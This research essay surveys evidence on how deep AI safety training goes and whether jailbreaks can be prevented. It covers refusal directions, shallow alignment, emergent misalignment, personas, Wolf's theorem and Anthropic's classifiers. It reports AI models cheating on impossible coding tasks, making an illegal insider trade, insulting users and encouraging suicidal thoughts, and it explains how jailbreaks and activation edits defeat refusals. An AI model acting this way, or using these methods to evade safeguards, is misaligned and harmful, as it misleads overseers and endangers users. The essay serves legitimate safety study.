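Sydney's behavior is hard to explain as users taking control, even though some users provoked it. The person who asked about *Avatar* only wanted a showtime. If, as Pope wrote, a model usually follows the most recent attempt to control it, Kevin Roose should have been able to stop Sydney's declarations of love by changing the subject.

Pope and Belrose could reply that Microsoft made poor use of the control it had. Pope wrote that developers can test a trained AI in millions of situations, and the early complaints from testers suggest that Microsoft could have caught the problem before the launch. The same complaints support an objection from Byrnes, who argued that people might not use an easy technical solution to controlling AI even if one existed.

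Narayanan and colleagues do not mention Sydney, but it fits their argument more easily. When a chatbot insults someone over a film listing, it accidentally harms an ordinary user, and they say the purpose of alignment is to prevent such accidents. If Microsoft used little or no RLHF, Sydney even supports their case for RLHF.

On this view, though, Sydney is a failure of alignment, not misuse. The optimists' defence of RLHF also depends on such accidents being rare in chatbots trained with it.

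### Is safety a property of the model?

In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor went further in *AI safety is not a model property*. They granted that developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but argued that most misuse would remain possible because it doesn't require a jailbreak. A phishing email, for example, tells someone about an urgent deadline and asks them to click on a link. The email is ordinary, and the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The only way to guarantee that a model refuses every phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails at all.

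Narayanan and Kapoor found that other kinds of misuse can also rely on requests that look harmless. Most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask is general biology. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context later. One study found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false ones. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted the main defences to be outside the model, in email scanners, lists of dangerous links and account monitoring. An analyst who sees hundreds of requests from one account can judge its purpose better than a model that has to decide on each request separately.

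They allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which models should refuse to make because they are wrong however they are used. They also limited the essay mostly to misuse and thought its argument applied less strongly to accidents and prompt injection.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the product or its surroundings. Developers have to judge each case, and a blanket rule against either doesn't help them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions, so the disagreement is mostly about how many there are.

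Models probably have enough context to refuse in more cases than the optimists allowed. The phishing example works because the model sees only the email. An agent that builds the fake web page, writes the message and sends it to a list of victims has most of the context it needs to refuse. A jailbreak matters more for such an agent, because the model's judgement could otherwise have stopped the crime.

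The argument about context also does not apply to misalignment. Whether an email will help a criminal depends on facts outside the model, but what a model learned in training largely determines whether it lies to its developer about having finished a task. The harm from such a lie still depends on where people use the model.

### The argument that alignment is happening by default

Narayanan and colleagues had left open whether alignment itself would improve, and some researchers now think it has gone surprisingly well. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth had earlier considered it plausible that alignment would succeed without a special breakthrough, but gave this only about a 10% chance. In late 2025 the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso was much more confident. He argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models learn from their training text what people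 consider good and bad, and that fine-tuning then moves them towards the good without much difficulty.

Garriga-Alonso argues that a jailbreak confuses a model about how to balance being helpful against avoiding harm, but doesn't turn it evil. The 2026 essay on inner misalignment treats the same confusion as proof that the model never learned the rule. Garriga-Alonso expected jailbreaks to become less of a problem as models grew more capable, and he checked this against a study by FAR.AI, a research organisation where he had worked. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to break. They did learn more from each example of an attack, but attackers still gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. The study gave defenders some reason to hope for the long run. He fairly described the result as basically a wash, which doesn't support his prediction.

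Garriga-Alonso's better evidence concerns how models respond to clear instructions. In one test, a model acting as a stock trader received an inside tip and heavy pressure from its managers, and made the illegal trade. He thought the model had reasonably inferred that its managers wanted it to. He cited a result in which system prompts that strongly discouraged such behaviour reduced it almost to zero, while prompts that encouraged it raised it almost to 100%. If he is right, the model was trying to do what people wanted but misjudged what that was.

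One reader cited Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5. The model cheated 35% of the time when given impossible programming tasks, even though the prompt told it not to and asked it to report the problem instead. This is hard to blame on unclear instructions. Other readers complained that chatbots invented quotations and then defended them. Garriga-Alonso attributed most of this to confusion, but conceded that false statements that happen to please the user might be a kind of misalignment that is hard to remove.

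Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported in early 2026 that he had left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. It also reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, whom the essay on inner misalignment counts among the optimists, was more guarded, telling the outlet that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, also thought the hardest part was still to come.

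Garriga-Alonso replies that developers don't have to get it right the first time. Models improve gradually and cost a great deal to build, so he doesn't expect any single new one to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and developers can learn from their failures. The jailbreaks fit that description well, since OpenAI and its competitors have failed in public many times and were able to retrain their models afterwards. But those failures were visible because users posted them online. Developers would learn much less from a model that hid its failures.

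## How deep safety training goes inside a model

Users found the early failures by reading what chatbots wrote. With an open model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download, researchers can also look inside and compare the model before and after safety training. This lets them check Yudkowsky's guess that training a model not to use an ability leaves the ability in place and adds a small local patch. People who agree with him often call safety training shallow, but they use the word for at least four different claims:

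1. **It affects only the first words of an answer.** Once past those words, the model continues much as the base model would.
2. **A few internal features carry it.** Altering a small part of the model's internal activity stops it refusing and leaves its other abilities intact.
3. **It fails on unfamiliar inputs.** The model refuses requests that resemble its training examples but grants the same requests in another form.
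4. **It leaves the model's aims unchanged.** The model behaves better but pursues whatever it pursued before.

How a model refuses requests doesn't establish whether its aims are good. A model could refuse through a single fragile mechanism and still have good values that show in other behavior. It could also refuse reliably in every format because refusing serves a bad aim.

### Two explanations from 2023

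In *Jailbroken*, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails. They called the first competing objectives. A developer trains a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Refusing may then mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing very improbable text. RLHF can build in this conflict, because it often penalises the model for moving too far from the base model's predictions.

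Their second reason was mismatched generalisation. A base model learns from far more kinds of text than safety training covers, so it may learn to read and answer requests in forms that no refusal example used.

The three researchers tried about thirty attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 forbidden requests based on the companies' own red teaming. The most successful attack on GPT-4 combined several simpler ones and worked for 94% of the requests. Another combination worked for 84% on Claude. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model.

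Two results fit mismatched generalisation particularly well. GPT-3.5 usually couldn't understand encoded requests, so encoding a harmful request almost never worked. GPT-4 could read them and complied with about a third, so its greater ability had created a gap in its safety training. Claude refused every role-play jailbreak, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format. It seems to have learned to refuse a kind of prompt rather than harmful requests, and other kinds of attack still worked.

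This is good evidence that safety training failed on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because neither company let outsiders inspect its models. The competing objectives explanation also doesn't fit the word "shallow" well, since a model may have thoroughly learned to refuse but also learned other things that sometimes outweigh refusing.

### The first words of an answer

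Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in an answer safety training makes a difference. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a tuned model gives each possible next token i the probability P(i), and its base model gives it Q(i), the divergence is

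D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an answer can open only with a refusal or with agreement. The tuned model refuses with probability 0.95 and the base model with probability 0.05. The divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is a large effect of training. Later in the answer, there are again two possible next words, and the tuned model gives one of them a probability of 0.55 where the base model gives it 0.50. The divergence there is about 0.005 nats, a negligible effect.

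Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to 330 forbidden requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the tuned and base versions of a model the request and the answer so far, then compared the two versions' predictions for the next token. For both Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later. Some of this decline could be because later words are easier for any model to predict.

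A second experiment makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. The tuned Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the researchers made the base model begin with a phrase of this kind, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Even a base model usually keeps refusing once its answer begins with a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by changing how answers begin.

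The reason is visible in the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x, where h₁ is the answer's first token:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model begins one, multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has begun. If training brings the first probability close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the second stays as high as it was in the base model. Ordinary training does little to lower the second, because people rarely write example answers that begin harmfully and then refuse, and during RLHF a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation for the reward model to penalise.

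When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned Llama 2 continued harmfully 42% of the time, and when given forty tokens, 57% of the time. This helps explain why the suffixes found by Zou and colleagues worked, since their search only had to make the model begin by agreeing.

Qi and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The two figures fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, with only a small loss in general quality. The divergence on later tokens also rose considerably. The success rate of suffix attacks fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests. Since some of these attacks still worked, the opening words cannot be the only weakness they exploit.

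Later work has found other ways to extend safety training further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) did it by training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the resulting models suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models trained by a standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful answers more clearly as they get longer. The signal is weak at the words of the answer but strong if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even when its internal activity contains the information it needs to stop.

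In 2024, safety training mainly affected the first words of an answer, at least in the models that Qi and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning on a few hundred well-chosen examples changed this, so the cause was what developers had trained on, not a limit of fine-tuning.

### One direction or several

A language model internally represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern in these numbers that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. Researchers have found directions that correspond to things like sentiment, humour and the language of a text.

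Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to refusal. They compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction that largely controlled refusal. When they suppressed it, the models answered many of the harmful requests they had previously refused. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

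Suppressing the direction barely affected most tests of knowledge and reasoning. This roughly matches Yudkowsky's guess that the restriction can be separated from the abilities it restricts. But suppression was less effective in some cases. With its usual system prompt, the largest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of test requests even with the direction suppressed.

More recent studies suggest that "one direction" is too simple a description of refusal, though "a few internal features" is still reasonable. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused. The study concluded that the kinds share a common core and add features of their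 own. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal.

A compact mechanism isn't necessarily superficial, because a model could represent something important compactly. It is more worrying for optimists that nothing else in the model prevented harmful answers once refusal stopped working. Llama 3 normally refused to write a defamatory article about a president's drug use, but it wrote the article when the refusal direction was suppressed. If the model had a separate aim of avoiding harm, it might have added a warning or written something harmless instead.

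That inference depends on what the direction represents, which Arditi and colleagues said they did not know. If it represents harm or danger, suppressing it might stop the model from recognising that a request is harmful, and then even a model with good values would comply.

*Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separates recognising harm from refusing. They found one direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's request, and another for refusal, at the tokens that follow the request. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place. The 2026 essay on inner misalignment lacked this kind of evidence, though models do not always use the signals that researchers can read in them.

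Some jailbreaks may work by keeping the model from properly detecting that a request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues studied the effect of one adversarial suffix in one small model. The suffix drew the model's attention away from the harmful request, and activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level they saw for harmless requests.

### Different jailbreaks, different mechanisms

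If every jailbreak worked through the same internal mechanism, a detector trained on some of them should recognise the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 methods. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the activations at the end of a prompt whether the jailbreak would succeed.

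The probes were more than 80% accurate on the kinds of attack in their training data for three of the five open models, and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and trained new probes, leaving out one method each time. Accuracy on the omitted method typically averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with no safety fine-tuning, where the probes worked better on the omitted methods.

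Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. This is compatible with a shared mechanism for refusal, since there can be many ways to keep that mechanism from activating. The probes' poor transfer between attacks could also mean that they had learned superficial signs of particular attacks. But when the researchers used the probes to alter the models' activations, the models became more or less likely to comply, as intended, so the probes had detected at least some features that affect compliance.

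The result helps explain why users saw patches followed by new exploits from 2022 onwards, because training a model against one route does not necessarily close the others. But the models had at most eight billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may differ.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can have surprisingly broad effects, although the research on refusal makes it look narrow. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), published in Nature, Jan Betley and his colleagues report that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes also led it to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the trained model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions,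 compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity.

The effect depended on why the model was writing insecure code. According to a referee's summary in the paper's *Peer Review File*, it did not appear when the users in the training examples had deliberately asked for such code. A teacher might write insecure code for a class, but someone who gives it to an unsuspecting user is probably malicious. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would write those answers and applied it elsewhere.

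*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature inside GPT-4o that was especially effective at making the model misaligned when researchers strengthened it. In the base model's training text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded strongly to jailbreaks that try to change the model's persona. Jailbreaks and emergent misalignment can therefore involve the same feature, which the base model learned before any safety training.

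In 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended this to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Bad fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. By adjusting single features, they could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the same features and found many stories about villains and domination.

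Other studies suggest that emergent misalignment is real but less uniform than this makes it sound:

- **It varies between questions.** Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict which questions would go wrong from the model's activations before the narrow training.
- **It depends on how the training is done.** *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. When the training could adjust only a small part of the model, insecure code brought out the bad persona. Training the whole model on identical data moved it away from that persona. The study's explanation is that adopting a ready-made persona is the cheapest way to fit the data when there is little room to learn anything else.
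- **Small features of the data matter.** *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. Much of this turned out to depend on the lengths of the answers. After correcting for length, the researchers could make models misaligned and realign them repeatedly.

Attempts to prevent the effect have had mixed results too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that suppressing the persona direction throughout a limited form of fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%. But when researchers trained a whole model while pushing it away from the persona, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 51%, apparently because the model compensated for the push by learning the persona more strongly.

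Pessimists can cite emergent misalignment as evidence that it takes little to undo a model's good behaviour. Optimists can reply that if a few bad examples change a model's character in general, good examples may do so too, so fine-tuning does more than install narrow habits. The optimists' inference is reasonable, but none of these experiments tested whether good character generalises as easily as bad character.

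### The model as an author of characters

These results fit a broader theory of chatbots, which Sam Marks, who had questioned the optimists' argument about jailbreaks, and his Anthropic colleagues Lindsey and Olah set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that a base model learns to write many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Under this theory, a person using a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

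A commenter on the 2026 essay had explained persona jailbreaks in a similar way. The theory also suggests that Sydney was a character that Microsoft's training and prompt had not defined well enough to keep stable.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the ordinary Assistant. The Assistant, reviewers and analysts were at one end of this axis, and bards and ghosts were towards the other. A base model had a nearly identical pattern, in which the Assistant's end corresponded to helpful human types such as therapists and consultants. Assistant training apparently built on a kind of character that was already there.

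Persona jailbreaks got harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the same questions without a jailbreak got them at most 4.5% of the time. Pushing activations along the axis towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common. The models usually stayed on topic and suggested something harmless, such as a boycott instead of sabotage, rather than refusing outright. This is some evidence that the Assistant persona includes more than a habit of refusing.

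Lu and colleagues concluded that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant persona. They simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. The persona remained fairly stable when the users wanted help with coding or writing. It drifted when they talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature, although nobody was attempting a jailbreak. In one conversation, Meta's Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

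In the tests, questions like Roose's about Bing's shadow self caused drift away from the Assistant persona. Practical requests tended to bring the persona back, though Roose's question about rakes did so only briefly with Bing. Nobody has run these tests on the model behind Sydney, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

To reduce drift, Lu and colleagues set a lower limit on how far the activations could move away from the Assistant:

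h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the Assistant Axis and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how Assistant-like the activations are. If it is above the limit τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds the missing amount. In the two models where the researchers tested this, it cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without making the models noticeably less capable. None of the models was among the most capable of its time, and none was using step-by-step reasoning.

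### Does training for good make bad easier?

Two related arguments hold that training a good persona makes its opposite easier to bring out. Cleo Nardo proposed the first in a 2023 forum post and called it the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Nardo argued that teaching a model what a polite, law-abiding assistant is like also requires specifying the opposite, and stories are full of characters who turn out to be the opposite of what they seemed. Nardo also argued that the switch would tend to go from good to bad, since a villain may pretend to be good for a while, but a good character has little reason to pretend to be a villain.

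The research on personas supports part of this. Models do learn villains from their training text, and both jailbreaks and bad fine-tuning can bring them out. But models that Lu and colleagues pushed toward the far end of the Assistant Axis often became mystical and theatrical, so that end of the axis isn't an evil assistant. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon was more likely to give harmful answers.

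The change can also reverse. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Alibaba's Qwen play a criminal who sold inside information. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the trials. This shows that a model can recover without anyone altering its internals, though one conversation isn't enough to establish how common such recoveries are.

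*The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, argues that a better-aligned model distinguishes good from bad more sharply, so an adversary who finds this distinction inside the model can reverse it more easily. The column calls Roose's conversation with Bing a "persona attack" and suggests that a prompt can exploit the same distinction. It also describes an adversary who uses a separate program to rewrite a good model's answers, but this attack would work no matter how deep the model's own training went.

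The column argues that better alignment makes models easier to subvert. It reports no experiments, and the evidence for the claim is mixed. The refusal direction shows that a clear internal distinction can be used to turn good behaviour off. But Lu and colleagues used a similar kind of distinction to make models safer, and when Qi and colleagues extended safety training further into an answer, several kinds of attack became less effective. If the claim always held, that extra training should have made the attacks more effective.

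### What each side can claim, and what would show a change of aims

Pessimists can claim that safety training has often failed on unfamiliar inputs, that refusal depends on a fairly compact mechanism, at least in open models, and that harmful characters survive training. None of this is evidence that a hidden aim lies behind the Assistant. The harmful characters in these experiments appear when a prompt, a researcher or bad training data brings them out.

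Optimists can claim that developers can fix the weakness in the first words of a response, and that the Assistant persona is more than a set of stock refusals. But they can't assume that a model will keep acting as a well-behaved Assistant, because an emotional conversation was enough to weaken the persona in experiments by Lu and colleagues.

The claim that training leaves a model's aims unchanged is harder to assess because it assumes that the base model had aims. If the persona account is right, a base model can write characters with many different aims, and training changes which character normally appears. The model might still have aims beyond those of its characters. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter post on the theory, leaves open whether training also gives models goals of their own, and adds that models may become less like personas with longer training. *Are we aligning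 the model or just its mask*, a forum post that applies the theory to common training methods, likewise makes its conclusions depend on how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains.

Researchers could investigate how deep safety training goes by stopping a model from refusing while leaving its recognition of harm intact, then seeing how it handles harmful requests. If it simply complied, that would suggest it had learned to refuse without acquiring an aim of avoiding harm. If it warned the potential victim or steered the user towards something safe, without being trained to, that would be evidence of a broader aim. Researchers would need to run the same test on the base model, because the behaviour might come from its original training text rather than from safety training.

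A convincing result would also have to hold in unfamiliar tasks and when the model writes other characters, because a change confined to the Assistant character would show only that the Assistant has good aims. It would also have to hold when the model has good reason to believe that nobody will check its work, because Alexander worries that a model might behave well only while someone is watching.

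## Whether jailbreaks can be prevented

Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about preventing jailbreaks because a decade of attempts to protect image classifiers had largely failed. That record is discouraging, but an image classifier normally has to label whatever picture it receives, while a chatbot can decline to answer and its developer can add a filter or close an account. However, the filter may also be a neural network, and Kolter's group had already fooled one.

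### What Wolf's theorem proves

One commenter on the 2026 essay had at first overstated a mathematical result as proof that nobody can fix jailbreaks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved something narrower. They choose a kind of behaviour, such as politeness, and give every possible sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average over the sentences it would write. They then describe the model's probabilities P as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

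P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. The theorem needs three assumptions:

1. **The bad component still exists.** Training may have made α tiny, but it is above zero.
2. **It stays bad.** Whatever the prompt, the average score of P₋ is no higher than some negative number γ.
3. **It stays distinguishable.** After any amount of text written by P₋, the two components' predictions for the next sentence differ on average by more than β, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

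If all three hold, then for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

In the proof, each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the model's odds that the text comes from that component. Suppose that ln 1/α is 20 and β is 10, which are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. The bad component then starts with a weight of about one in 485 million. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives 2.6, so three sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

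The researchers tried this on a Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract a bad component from a real model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in. Text sampled from the copy made the original model disagreeable after about three sentences, as their estimates had implied. They also proved that using a system prompt, or generating several answers and keeping the best one, forces the attacker to write a longer prompt but does not remove the problem.

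Wolf and colleagues claim in their abstract that prompts can trigger any behaviour a model has some chance of showing. But their theorem also assumes that the model contains a component that stays harmful after every prompt. A model that occasionally writes something harmful and then takes it back need not contain such a component. The paper leaves open how well real models fit its description.

The theorem also concerns a model with fixed weights that has to produce some answer. It doesn't cover a separate program that can stop the answer from reaching the user. Even if its assumptions hold for every chatbot, it doesn't rule out a product that nobody can jailbreak in practice.

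### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic built a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not help with. The list allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping to purify restricted chemicals. The team had a language model write example requests and answers for each category, then varied them by translating, paraphrasing and adding known kinds of jailbreak.

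The team used these examples to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the whole answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through. In the models that Qi and colleagues studied, safety training was weak once an answer had begun.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of the jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though some did extract harmful information. One seemed to succeed, but only because of a software error that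 a real attacker could also have used, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did. A more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. The bounty hunters attacked the stricter prototype, so their results should not be combined with the 95% figure, which comes from the more practical version.

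### Average and worst-case failure

A 95% block rate is an average over a set of attempts, and an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the safeguard let through a tenth as many, an attacker would need 10,000 attempts for the same chance, and a computer program can make that many.

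Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, but a thousand variations on an idea that the classifier recognises may all fail. The developer may also notice the attempts and close the account. For these reasons, the time skilled people need to find a working attack is usually more informative than a block rate.

By that measure, the 2025 design fell short. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of Anthropic's earlier system found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. Four of these attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

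Some attacks succeeded because the output classifier judged answers without seeing the questions, so the new design reads both together. That made it more expensive, and the team then cut the cost by checking in two stages. In the final version, a probe reads the chatbot's activations in every conversation and passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. Anthropic's own tests gave these results:

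| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Worked for all eight questions | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

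The final system uses far less compute, but its gain in security is less certain because it faced fewer attempts. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities occur independently, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

The zeros in the table also don't show that no universal jailbreak exists. Expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

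Attackers who get past the safeguards may also end up with a less capable model. Two attacks of the kind that had beaten the earlier system lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce the model's capabilities less.

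### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute attacks companies' models to test their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they tried. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

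However, some systems had become much harder to break. The institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first with a publicly known jailbreak. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

Progress against jailbreaks was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably more robust. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributed most of the variation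 to how much work companies had put into their defences. This counts against Garriga-Alonso's expectation that jailbreaks would fade as models became more capable.

Attackers improved as well. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, according to The Decoder, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and in six hours developed a jailbreak that worked for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

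In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, whose earlier study Garriga-Alonso had cited, measured robustness by how much it cost to find a jailbreak. It built a program that recombined known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked for more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding an attack that worked across every area cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

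FAR.AI concluded that the gap is fixable because every weakness it found already has a known defence. That is a good reason to expect more from the weaker companies, but a test built from known techniques can't measure how well a model would resist new ones. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 documentation that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reportedly blocked those attacks, and the institute expected further work to uncover similar ones. If so, a team of experts could jailbreak a model that had resisted a cheap automated attacker.

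### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The case of Fable 5 showed that the definition of a failure can matter a great deal. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to a small group of trusted organisations. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

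Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already public, and it said other available models could find them without a jailbreak. It disagreed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling the product, and argued that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models.

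In the statement, Anthropic also distinguished narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. It said that testers, including the UK institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. But it suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance, and thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect successful ones quickly.

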